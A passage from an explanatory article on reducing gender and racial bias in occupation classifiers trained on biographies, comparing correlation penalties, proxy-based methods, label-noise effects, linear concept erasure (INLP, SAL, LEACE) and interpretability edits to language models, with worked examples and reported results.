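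The CoCL penalty is the absolute value of this number, 0.15. For CluCL, the average is 0.8 in the men's cluster and 0.5 in the women's, so the penalty is the square of the 0.3 difference, 0.09.

The average cross-entropy for these four people is 0.47. If λ is 2, the total loss is 0.77 with CoCL and 0.65 with CluCL. Raising the women's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.7 would reduce either penalty to zero and lower the cross-entropy to 0.23. Training will therefore push these probabilities up if the women's biographies contain the necessary evidence.

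Lowering the men's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 would also remove the penalty. The cross-entropy would rise to 0.71, which is still below the total loss of 0.77 with CoCL. A strong enough penalty can therefore mean that making a classifier worse at recognising men lowers the total loss, without helping women. With CluCL, the same change would increase the total loss from 0.65 to 0.71.

The same λ also has different effects with the two penalties. If the difference between the men's and women's averages fell from 0.3 to 0.15, the CoCL penalty would halve, but the CluCL penalty would fall to a quarter of its size because it squares the difference, so CluCL has little effect on small differences. CoCL also depends on the scale of the embeddings, and multiplying every coordinate by ten would make the penalty ten times as large. Comparing the two at the same λ therefore doesn't show which method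 is better.

### Gaps that the penalties miss

A covariance of zero rules out only a linear relationship. Suppose that three surgeons have name coordinates of −1, 0 and +1, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The two ends cancel out:

[(0.2 × −1) + (−0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 1)] / 3 = 0.

If the coordinate represents gender, the person in the middle has a name that both women and men use, and CoCL does not penalise the classifier for missing this person. CluCL with three clusters would give a penalty of 0.24. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and another may well separate the middle group from the rest, so exact cancellation is less likely in practice than in this example.

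The other problem is that both penalties compare average probabilities, not the predictions themselves. Suppose the only options are surgeon and physician, so the classifier predicts "surgeon" whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. Two male surgeons each have a probability of 0.6, and two female surgeons have 0.95 and 0.25. Both groups average 0.6, so both penalties are zero, but the classifier correctly classifies both men and only one of the women. Conversely, if both men had 0.9 and both women 0.6, it would classify everyone correctly, yet the CoCL penalty would be 0.15.

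The obvious alternative, penalising the TPR gap directly, is difficult during training because a TPR changes only when someone's probability crosses the cutoff. A slight change in the weights usually moves nobody across it, so there is no indication of which direction would reduce the gap. Probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so they are a workable substitute.

### Results on income data

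Romanov and colleagues first tested the penalties on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting from census information whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset contains no names, so they assigned each person a real first name. They sorted the names into four categories, by whether most of their bearers are white and whether most are male, then picked a random name for each person from the category that matched their recorded race and sex.

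The table gives results averaged over four runs. Balanced TPR is the average of the TPRs for the two income classes, and the gaps are root mean squares, in percentage points.

| Training | Balanced TPR | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.5% | 29.9 | 12.0 |
| CluCL, λ = 1 | 78.8% | 27.8 | 12.1 |
| CluCL, λ = 2 | 79.3% | 25.9 | 8.5 |
| CoCL, λ = 1 | 79.4% | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| CoCL, λ = 2 | 79.0% | 16.3 | 8.0 |

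CoCL with λ = 2 nearly halved the gender gap and lowered the balanced TPR by only half a point. With λ = 6, the gender gap fell to 4.6 points and the race gap to 3.8, but the balanced TPR fell by 7.3 per cent. This apparently means percentage points, which would leave the balanced TPR at about 72 per cent. Closing the gender gap completely reduced the balanced TPR to 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two classes.

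These results show that the method can work under very favourable conditions. The researchers had put the information about race and gender into the names themselves. The classifier also received each person's sex and race as inputs. CoCL brought the weights of these inputs close to zero, but deleting the inputs would have been simpler. Romanov and colleagues did not report how CoCL compared with deletion. Deletion would still have left some information about sex, since the dataset also records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

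The weight for age also shrank, and Romanov and colleagues suggest that CoCL may have reduced some form of age bias. Penalising correlation with real names could do this, because real names indicate when a person was born. But the names in this test depended only on race and sex, so the weight must have fallen for another reason. Perhaps age is correlated with sex or race in the data, or the penalty weakened the predictions in general.

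### Results on biographies

The improvement was much smaller on Bias in Bios, where the biographies come with real names. The next table gives the RMS gaps in percentage points for the original text and for text without first names and pronouns.

| Training | Gender gap, original | Gender gap, scrubbed | Race gap, original | Race gap, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.3 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
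| CluCL, λ = 1 | 16.8 | 10.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| CluCL, λ = 2 | 16.5 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| CoCL, λ = 1 | 16.8 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| CoCL, λ = 2 | 16.9 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

On the original text, the best penalty lowered the gender gap by 0.8 points, while scrubbing alone lowered it by 6.2 points. Combining the two lowered it by at most another 0.4 points, and in one of the four cases was slightly worse than scrubbing alone. The penalties never lowered the balanced TPR by more than a point. But they also did little to narrow the gender gap in the worst occupation, where it was 51.1 points without a penalty and between 48.6 and 51.2 points with one.

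Even the 0.4 points may be partly luck. It is the best of four results, each an average of four runs, and Romanov and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. An employer who can do only one of these should scrub the text.

For race, by contrast, CluCL narrowed the gap more than scrubbing did. CluCL lowered it by 0.4 points on the original text, while scrubbing lowered it by only 0.2, probably because scrubbing leaves surnames in place. However, the race labels were guessed from names. A penalty that makes a classifier less dependent on names will narrow a gap between groups defined by their names, whether or not it helps people whose race was guessed wrongly as much. The race results are therefore weaker evidence than the gender results.

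The main reason for the small gains seems to be overfitting, which means that a program adapts to its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The classifier had over 300,000 weights, one for each combination of 28 occupations and more than 11,000 words, and learned them from about 258,000 biographies. Romanov and colleagues report that the gender gap on the training data was only 5 points when λ was 2, so the penalty worked on those biographies. Part of this effect may have come from words that happened to occur in the biographies of particular female surgeons, such as the name of a hospital, which wouldn't help the classifier recognise other female surgeons. Two standard remedies, dropout and weight regularisation, reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it. Scrubbing doesn't have this problem, because it removes pronouns from new biographies as well as from the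 training ones.

The weights for "surgeon" support the same conclusion. Without a penalty, "she" and "her" had large negative weights and "he" had a positive one. CoCL moved all three towards zero, but much less than it had moved the weights for sex in the income data. It is unclear why Romanov and colleagues report weights for these pronouns, since they write that they dropped the most common tenth of all words, which should have included them.

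The researchers chose a very simple classifier so that they could inspect its weights. The method might work better or worse with a modern language model. Such a model has more weights, so it could overfit more, but it also starts with knowledge of language that makes it less dependent on chance features of the training data.

The closest thing to a replication is *Social Norm Bias* (2021), by Cheng and Mackey with De-Arteaga and Kalai, who both helped develop CoCL. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on scrubbed biographies using CoCL with λ = 2 and found a gender gap of 7.4 points. Another method, which used gender labels to give more weight to the less common gender in each occupation, left a gap of 7.8 points, so CoCL did about as well without those labels. But they don't report the gap for an untreated classifier, and they used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each occupation,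 so these figures can't be compared with the earlier 10.8 points. They also found that the predictions still favoured people whose biographies fitted the gender norms of their occupation.

### Penalties that use the protected attribute

CoCL adapts an earlier idea from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, who assumed that the protected attribute is known during training. A simple classifier for yes-or-no decisions gives each person a score and says yes if the score is positive. Zafar and colleagues call this score the signed distance from the decision boundary. They limited its covariance with the protected attribute z:

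−c ≤ average of (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ ≤ c,

where dᵢ is the score and c is a threshold that the engineer chooses. As with CoCL, the classifier doesn't need the attribute once it is in use.

Zafar and colleagues aimed to meet the "80 per cent rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports as a test of indirect discrimination. The rule says that the share of one group that receives a favourable decision should be at least 80 per cent of the other group's share. They could not build the rule into training directly, because the quantity it uses changes in jumps, as a TPR does. They limited the covariance instead, which also keeps the problem convex, so that training can reliably find the best solution. But they acknowledge that they observed the link between a small covariance and the 80 per cent rule in their data and did not prove it.

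The two methods differ most in whom they compare. Zafar and colleagues compute the covariance over everyone, which makes it a softened form of demographic parity. In the invented pool of 40 women and 40 men, 10 of the women and 20 of the men are surgeons. A classifier that gives every surgeon +1 and every physician −1 makes no mistakes, but its scores average −0.5 for women and zero for men. With z equal to 1 for men and 0 for women, the covariance is 0.125, so a threshold of zero would rule this classifier out. CoCL would be zero for the same classifier if it gave everyone's true occupation a probability of one.

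Zafar and colleagues made this choice for cases where past decisions may have been discriminatory and matching them would reproduce the discrimination. They recommend a different measure when the true outcomes are known, as they are in occupation classification, so CoCL's comparison is more suitable here.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports experiments on the Adult dataset with a method that makes a model's internal representation independent of group membership. Averaged over three runs, the demographic parity gap fell from about 39 points to 4, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 28 points to 40. Conditioning on the true label, as CoCL does, still left an equal opportunity gap of about 43 points. A penalty with the right objective may therefore fail to achieve it, so engineers have to measure the gap that matters, not just the one the penalty reduces.

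Zafar and colleagues also found the levelling down shown in the worked example in a real dataset of 41,188 bank customers. The task was to predict who would subscribe to a savings product, and the constraint was meant to equalise predictions between customers aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. The classifier met it only by withdrawing favourable predictions from the younger and older customers. To prevent this, they wrote a second version that minimises the covariance without making chosen individuals worse off. It was equally fair but less accurate. Romanov and colleagues did not include such a safeguard, but an engineer could add one to CoCL in the same way.

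### Proxies in place of protected groups

If nobody knows people's real groups, an engineer can try to equalise results across proxy groups and hope that the real groups benefit. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues tested this at Google in *Proxy Fairness* (2018). They suggest, for example, that a university could use applicants' last names as a proxy for ethnic background. Their method takes a finished classifier and adds a fixed amount to the score of everyone in a given proxy group. Unlike CoCL, it therefore needs the proxy whenever the classifier is in use.

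The most surprising experiment used race as a proxy for gender on the Adult data, and gender as a proxy for race. This worked quite well when the goal was accurate coverage, which means that the classifier should label the correct share of each group as high earners. The gender error fell from 2.8 to 1.5 points, and the race error from 3.7 to 2.2.

When the goal was equal opportunity, it barely worked. The gender error fell from 6.0 to 5.6 points, although using gender itself would have cut it to 0.4. The race error fell only from 8.7 to 8.5. Gupta and colleagues suspect that equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on how the true outcomes are distributed within each group. CluCL and CoCL pursue a version of equal opportunity, so this is another reason not to expect too much of them, though a name is a much better proxy for gender than race is.

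Gupta and colleagues also found overfitting. When they adjusted a recommendation system separately for 24 languages, the error on the training data fell to zero, but the error on new data rose from 24.0 to 25.3 points. Some of the languages had very few examples. Limiting the adjustment to the ten largest languages lowered the error on new data to 22.8 points but did nothing for speakers of the other languages.

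*Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2021) contains a theorem that determines how good a proxy has to be. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, so if a proxy's correlation with the protected attribute is cos α, the angle between them is α. If the prediction is uncorrelated with the proxy, the angle between those two is 90 degrees. The angle between the prediction and the protected attribute must then lie between 90 − α and 90 + α degrees, so their correlation can be anything from −sin α to sin α.

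Zhao and colleagues use the theorem to justify their method, which penalises correlation with several related features at once and learns how much weight to give each. The theorem sets a tight limit only if the proxy correlates very strongly with gender. If that correlation is 0.99, the remaining correlation between prediction and gender is at most 0.14. If it is 0.9, the limit is 0.44, and if it is 0.5, the limit is 0.87. These are worst cases, and the correlation left in practice may be much smaller. But they suggest that a penalty on names protects much more strongly against gender bias than against racial bias in the United States, where people of different races share most first names.

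### Errors in the proxy

Suppose an engineer uses software to guess gender from names, and it is wrong for a random 10 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men. The data contain equal numbers of female and male surgeons, and the classifier recognises 50 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men. Among the surgeons labelled women, the true positive rate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53 per cent, and among those labelled men it is 77 per cent. The measured gap is therefore 24 points, while the real gap is 30. In this setup, an error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, so with 30 per cent errors only 12 of the 30 points would be measured.

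A penalty based on such labels is correspondingly weaker. *FairSplit* (2026), which proposes a way of making classifiers fair using group labels, includes a test of this on photographs of celebrities. Without treatment, the demographic parity gap was 52.8 points. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, it fell to 28.3 points, but with 30 per cent wrong it was 53.1, which erased the benefit. With 30 per cent of the labels missing and the rest correct, the gap was only 28.0 points. This suggests that it is better to leave people with ambiguous names, such as Leslie or Alex, out of the penalty than to guess their gender.

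Random errors are fairly easy to correct for, because they shrink the gap without changing its direction. An engineer who knows the error rate can require a smaller measured gap. With 10 per cent errors, the measured gap must stay below 4 points to keep the real one below 5. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) develops this idea for several measures of fairness.

Errors in guessing race from names are rarely random. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) uses insurance records from North Carolina, linked to the voter register, to compare people's recorded race with guesses based on their names and addresses. The errors depended on a neighbourhood's racial composition and wealth. They made disparities look smaller than they were, even when the guesses were accurate overall, and could also make a disparity appear where there was none. This is another reason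 to think that the racial gap measured on Bias in Bios is too low.

Systematic errors can also hide a gap completely. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives mathematical counterexamples in which predictions are perfectly fair with respect to the best guess of a protected attribute but not with respect to the attribute itself. For a simpler example, suppose there are ten female and ten male surgeons, and the software labels two of the women as men because they are called Alex. The classifier recognises six of the other eight women, nine of the men and neither Alex. The TPR is then 75 per cent for both labelled groups (6 of 8 and 9 of 12), but the real TPRs are 60 per cent for women and 90 per cent for men.

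Several imperfect guesses can be better than one. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) describes a way to estimate the error rates of programs that guess a missing attribute from how often they agree, and then correct the measured fairness gap. It works best with at least three programs whose errors are unrelated, for example because they learned from different data. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, where the programs were right only 69 per cent of the time, the correction reduced the error in the estimated equal opportunity gap from 54 to 13 per cent for one classifier. This might be hard to repeat with names, because programs that rely on birth records will share errors, such as guessing that women called Alex are men.

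### Methods from 2022 to 2026

A 2025 survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguishes methods that predict a specific missing attribute, such as gender, from methods that leave the groups unspecified. CoCL is of the second kind. Because it doesn't specify what a name signals, it can in principle reduce biases that nobody has thought to look for, but it can also target differences that nobody minds.

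In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) predict gender from the text instead of the name. They train a network, which they call the demonic model, on a separate dataset where gender is known. They then apply it to the texts they want to classify, and penalise any dependence between its internal representation and that of the main classifier. They developed the method partly because it could help employers who cannot collect applicants' gender. The predictions will contain errors, and they cite research from 2023 which found that inferred attributes can worsen the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

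Their penalty also avoids the first failure of CoCL. It compares the observed combinations of two quantities with those expected if the quantities were unrelated, so it can detect relationships that aren't linear. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses another such measure, distance covariance, and includes Bias in Bios among its tests. Distance covariance measures whether pairs of people who are far apart in one respect tend to be far apart in the other. For the three surgeons with coordinates of −1, 0 and +1, its square is about 0.06, whereas the ordinary covariance is zero. The method needs gender labels, but the mathematics would also allow name embeddings in their place.

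*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a framework from November 2026, goes back to changing the inputs. It identifies features, such as surnames, that are closely linked to a protected attribute, and adjusts their values to weaken the link instead of deleting them. Because it handles each feature separately, it would not adjust words in a biography that reveal little individually but may together reveal a person's gender.

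*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) is appealing because it requires neither names nor protected attributes. While the main classifier trains, a second program, which is given no information about the task, predicts whether the classifier will get each biography right. If this is easy to predict, the classifier is probably relying on something superficial, such as gender, so *BLIND* gives that biography less weight in the loss.

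A test of BLIND on Bias in Bios used BERT and test data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The RMS gender gap was 13.6 points without treatment and 13.7 points with BLIND, while accuracy fell from 86.4 to 82.6 per cent. Scrubbing lowered the gap to 12.3 points and left accuracy at 86.3 per cent. With DeBERTa, a later model, BLIND lowered the gap from 13.4 to 12.3 points, and scrubbing lowered it to 10.7. With both models, the gap was larger when BLIND was added to scrubbing than with scrubbing alone.

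A version of the method that did use gender labels matched scrubbing on BERT, with a gap of 12.2 points. Combining the two reduced the gap to 11.1 points, the lowest for that model, so using gender labels during training can reduce the gap further than deleting words alone. Accuracy with the combination was 83.0 per cent, a loss of about three correct predictions in every hundred.

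## Removing gender from a model's internal representation

An engineer can change the numbers that a language model computes from a text instead of finding and removing every word that reveals gender. BERT, for example, can represent a whole biography as one vector, a list of 768 numbers, and an occupation classifier can work from that vector alone. If the vector contained no information about gender, the classifier could not use gender, whichever words in the text revealed it.

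A vector is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions. If a linear classifier (one that only adds up weighted numbers) predicts gender, its weights define a direction in that space, with women's biographies tending towards one end and men's towards the other. Removing gender means finding such directions and giving every biography the same position along them.

### Early attempts

Removing the obvious gender direction from word embeddings, the one from "he" to "she", leaves much of the gender information in place. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Null It Out*, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man", a classifier was still right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent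 when they instead removed ten directions that a program had learned from the data.

Adversarial removal trains a second network, the adversary, to predict gender from the main model's vectors, while the main model learns to predict occupations and to make the adversary fail. Ravfogel and colleagues describe such systems as notoriously hard to train. They cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg in which a new classifier could often still recover the attribute after the adversary had failed. The method can also reduce accuracy. In a comparison on scrubbed biographies in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025), the adversarial method AdvEns had the smallest RMS gap, 6.1 points, but an accuracy of only 60.2 per cent.

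### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which needs no adversary and leaves the language model itself unchanged. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, then removes the direction that the classifier used. If w is the classifier's list of weights, scaled to length one, each vector x becomes

Px = x − (w · x) w.

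The dot product w · x multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the position of x along w. Subtracting that much of w from x leaves a vector whose position along w is zero. The classifier's nullspace is the set of all such vectors.

In an invented example with two dimensions, the gender classifier has the weights (0.6, 0.8), and a positive score means "woman".

| Biography | Vector | Gender score | Vector after projection |
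|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Male surgeon | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Female nurse | (0.4, 2.2) | 2.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

All three vectors now have a gender score of zero. The two surgeons' vectors, which were far apart, are now almost the same, and the nurse's is still far from both. This works because occupation in this example varies mostly along another direction. If surgeons and nurses had differed only along w, the projection would have erased the difference between their occupations too.

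One projection is rarely enough, because a real model spreads information about gender over many directions. INLP trains a new gender classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. For BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 gender classifiers in succession, then trained a new occupation classifier on the resulting vectors.

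They also adapted the method to this task by training the gender classifier in each round on people from a single occupation, chosen at random. They did this because gender may still be predictable within an occupation, such as nursing, even if it is unpredictable in the dataset as a whole.

The table gives their results on Bias in Bios, with names and pronouns left in the text. The gaps are RMS, in percentage points, and the correlation is between women's share of an occupation and their TPR gap in it.

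| Representation | Accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after | Correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2%, 80.1% | 20.3, 12.4 | 0.89, 0.67 |
| Word embeddings, added up | 78.1%, 73.0% | 18.4, 8.9 | 0.90, 0.43 |
| BERT | 80.9%, 75.2% | 18.4, 9.5 | 0.88, 0.47 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for BERT and for word embeddings, but it lowered the accuracy of both by more than five points. The bag-of-words classifier gained accuracy, which Ravfogel and colleagues do not explain. A bag of words has thousands of dimensions, so removing 100 of them discards little information and may even have reduced overfitting.

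Each weight in the bag-of-words classifier corresponds to a word, so comparing the weights before and after INLP also shows which words it affected. The weights for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, so INLP did part of what scrubbing does without anyone supplying a list of words. The weights for some words with no apparent connection to gender also changed a lot, perhaps because of chance correlations in the data.

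### Spectral removal and LEACE

In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds gender directions without training any gender classifiers. SAL computes the covariance between each number in the vectors and the gender label. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to rank directions by how strongly they vary with gender, and removes the top one or two. For BERT's vectors, SAL took 0.35 seconds and INLP took 35 minutes.

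Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear removal is complete if and only if the average vector is the same for women and men. Complete means that no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for each group is its score for that group's average vector. If those vectors are the same, both groups have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing everyone's score with that average never raises the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

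LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the average vectors for each gender equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, removes the direction that correlates with gender, and reverses the rescaling. For a binary attribute, it removes a single dimension. When Belrose and colleagues tried to erase 18 grammatical categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 without fully erasing the categories.

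The next table compares the methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies.

| Study | Method | Accuracy, before and after | RMS gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | INLP | 80.9%, 75.2% | 18.4, 9.5 |
| Shao and colleagues | INLP | 80%, 69% | 21, 6 |
| Shao and colleagues | SAL, one direction | 80%, 78% | 21, 17 |
| Shao and colleagues | SAL, two directions | 80%, 78% | 21, 9 |
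| Belrose and colleagues | LEACE | 79.3%, 77.3% | 19.8, 8.4 |

SAL and LEACE achieved most of the reduction while losing about two points of accuracy. Shao and colleagues used only 115,000 biographies, which may be why INLP lost so much more accuracy in their test than in the original study. INLP still had the smallest gap there, at 6 points, so an engineer who cares only about the gap might prefer it. But that gap is less impressive because the classifier was wrong about 31 per cent of people instead of 20.

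Another option is to swap gender in the vectors instead of removing it. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) adds the altered vectors to the training data, much as counterfactual data augmentation adds texts with swapped words. On biographies, this lowered the correlation between gaps and gender imbalance from 0.81 to 0.69 without reducing accuracy. The average gap, weighted by occupation size, fell only from 7 to 6 points.

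### What linear removal leaves behind

INLP, SAL and LEACE protect only against linear prediction of gender. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) for both genders, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would give everyone a probability of one half of being a woman. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for both women and −1 for both men, so a program that can multiply them can identify everyone's gender.

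Nonlinear classifiers can predict gender from word embeddings even when linear ones no longer can. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85 per cent accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions from word embeddings.

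They also developed a nonlinear version of SAL that uses kernels, which are more flexible measures of the similarity between two vectors. It worked well on word embeddings but not reliably on biographies. With one kernel, the gap fell from 33 to 25 points and accuracy stayed at 77 per cent. With another, the gap grew from 23 to 31 points. The calculations were so slow that they used only 15,000 biographies for training. Belrose and colleagues note that removing gender with one kernel tends not to protect against classifiers that use other kernels. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier damages the vectors unless the person doing it knows in detail how the data arose.

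If the occupation classifier is linear, it cannot use gender information that only a nonlinear program can find. This protection fails if an engineer later feeds the vectors into a deeper network. It is also only approximate for new biographies, because the average vectors of women and men are exactly equal only in the data used to find the directions.

### Hidden gender, unequal results

Even removing all linear information about gender does not necessarily equalise true positive rates. The LEACE result in the table apparently comes from an occupation classifier trained before the erasure. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but the RMS gap almost doubled, from 8.4 to 15.8 points, only four points below the gap without erasure.

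This is probably because LEACE equalises women's and men's averages over all the biographies together. Female surgeons can still differ from male surgeons in one direction, while female teachers, for example, could differ from male teachers in the opposite direction. These differences cancel out overall, so LEACE leaves them in place, and the refitted classifier can use them.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a yes-or-no task is associated with a binary attribute, no linear method can remove the attribute both overall and within each answer to the task without destroying the linear information about the task.

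The pool of 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons used earlier shows why. Surgeons make up 13.8 per cent of the women in it and 90.4 per cent of the men, so a perfect score of 1 for every surgeon and 0 for every nurse averages 0.138 for women and 0.904 for men. Overall erasure requires these averages to be equal. To achieve that while keeping surgeons one point above nurses of the same gender, every woman's score must rise by 0.766 relative to the men's. This creates a gender difference among people with the same job where there was none. Female nurses then score 0.766 and male surgeons 1, so a little random variation is enough to confuse them.

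The effect would be milder in the full dataset, because surgeons are a small minority of both women and men. But it shows that erasing gender overall promotes a weaker form of demographic parity, since it gives women and men the same average on every linear score. Engineers who want equal opportunity should instead erase gender within each occupation. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that does this for binary tasks and tested it on photographs and chest X-rays. INLP trains on one occupation at a time with the same aim, which may be why its gap stayed low even though Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shao and colleagues also retrained theirs after removing two directions overall, and their gap stayed at 9 points.

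Tests of other fairness methods confirm that hiding gender is not the same as equalising results. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) compares several methods on biographies of people in medical occupations. It uses 3,000 biographies from five other professions to test how much each classifier's vectors reveal about gender, so that gender cannot be inferred from medical specialty. With all but one method, gender could be predicted more than 95 per cent of the time, which was more often than when no fairness method was used. The exception, FAIR-GN, hid gender best but did worse than every other fairness method on both measures of fair results.

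*Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) measures "leakage", how well a linear classifier can recover gender from a model's internal representations, separately from gaps in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women. It also combines the two with accuracy in a single score, where accuracy has half the weight and TPR gaps and leakage have a quarter each. A method could therefore improve its score by hiding gender without helping the classifier identify more female surgeons. Leakage matters if a company shares the representations with others, who might use them to infer people's gender. A recruiter who receives only names and predicted occupations is affected by the TPR gaps instead.

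### The need for gender labels

INLP, SAL and LEACE all require gender labels for the people in the training data, whereas CoCL requires only their names. An employer may not have gender labels for its own files, and race labels are even harder to get.

SAL may need only a small labelled sample. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave SAL racial labels for only 5,000 of them, inferred from the writers' neighbourhoods. In the most unbalanced data, removing two directions with SAL lowered the TPR gap from 40 to 17 points and accuracy from 72 to 71 per cent. INLP lowered accuracy to 57 per cent in the same test, not much better than guessing.

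In principle, LEACE could also work without gender labels. Belrose and colleagues show that it works for attributes measured on a continuous scale, although the guarantee then covers only predictions judged by squared error. An engineer could therefore erase whatever varies with people's name embeddings, which would resemble applying CoCL to the vectors instead of the predictions. But a name embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so LEACE might have to remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which could also remove much of the information about occupations.

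### Editing hiring models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found race and gender directions without labelling real people. They used short, machine-written descriptions of decisions about people whose race and gender were known by design. For every layer of a language model, they averaged the internal vectors for each group and took the difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies.

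They then moved every vector to the midpoint between the groups. If u is the direction, scaled to length one, and b is the midpoint, a vector v becomes

v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose the model's representations of women average 2 along the gender direction and those of men average −1. The edit moves every representation to the midpoint, 0.5, along that direction, whether it started at 1.8 or −3. Setting the position to zero instead, as INLP does, left some models unable to give valid answers, probably because zero can be far from any value the model normally produces.

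Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on real information technology résumés with the names changed. Without the edit, the racial difference in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B reached 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates when the prompt described a real company, despite an instruction not to discriminate. Editing the vectors reduced such differences to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1.

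The edit also worked when the cue was not a name. The models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Editing with directions found using explicit information about race reduced this difference, which deleting names from the résumés would not have done.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks compared the same résumés under different identities, so their results are evidence of something close to name-swap invariance. Nobody had established which candidates deserved an interview, so the study could not measure equal opportunity. It also covered only Black and White candidates, and only women and men. An employer needs access to the model's internal vectors to make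 this edit, and companies that sell access to closed models usually do not provide them.

### Neurons in Llama

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* changes individual neurons, which here means single numbers in the last internal vector before a model chooses a word. It also works from artificial sentences. The more successful of its two versions asks Llama to complete sentences about women and men with stereotyped words such as "cheerleader". To estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the two sets of answers, it raises the neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adds up the effects. It then fixes the neurons that contribute most at a constant value. The tested settings fixed between 10 and 40 per cent of the neurons in the vector.

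*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports these results for a reduced version of Bias in Bios:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 72.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, edited | 71.2% | 70.6% | 71.6% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 71.5% | 74.8% | 68.7% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited | 75.0% | 79.4% | 70.0% | 10.5 |

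These are large reductions. The drop from 28.5 to 6.5 points also suggests that chance explains less of the original gap than one might expect from such a small dataset, since random differences between small groups would probably have survived the edit. But in Llama 3.1, women's accuracy fell by almost six points while men's rose by about two, so part of the improvement looks like levelling down. In Llama 3.2, both groups' accuracy rose, but the difference between their overall accuracies grew from 6 to 9 points. This is compatible with a smaller RMS gap because women and men hold different occupations, some of which are easier to recognise.

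The choice of neurons greatly affects how much the gap shrinks. The other version of the method, which selects neurons that affect which gender Llama predicts from a stereotyped word, lowered the gap in Llama 3.1 only to 26.4 points.

### Features that people can recognise

A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what fixing its value will remove. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as language associated with women.

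A deliberately extreme test used Bias in Bios to train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses when all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. These labels don't show whether the task is to predict occupation or gender. The classifier was then tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Their method, called SHIFT, first finds the features that most affect the classifier's predictions, in this case 67. The researchers looked at texts that activated each one, judged that 55 were irrelevant to the job, and set those to zero. The table shows how often the output matched the person's occupation, how often it matched their gender, and the accuracy on occupation for the worst of the four groups. A 50 per cent match with gender would mean the output was unrelated to gender.

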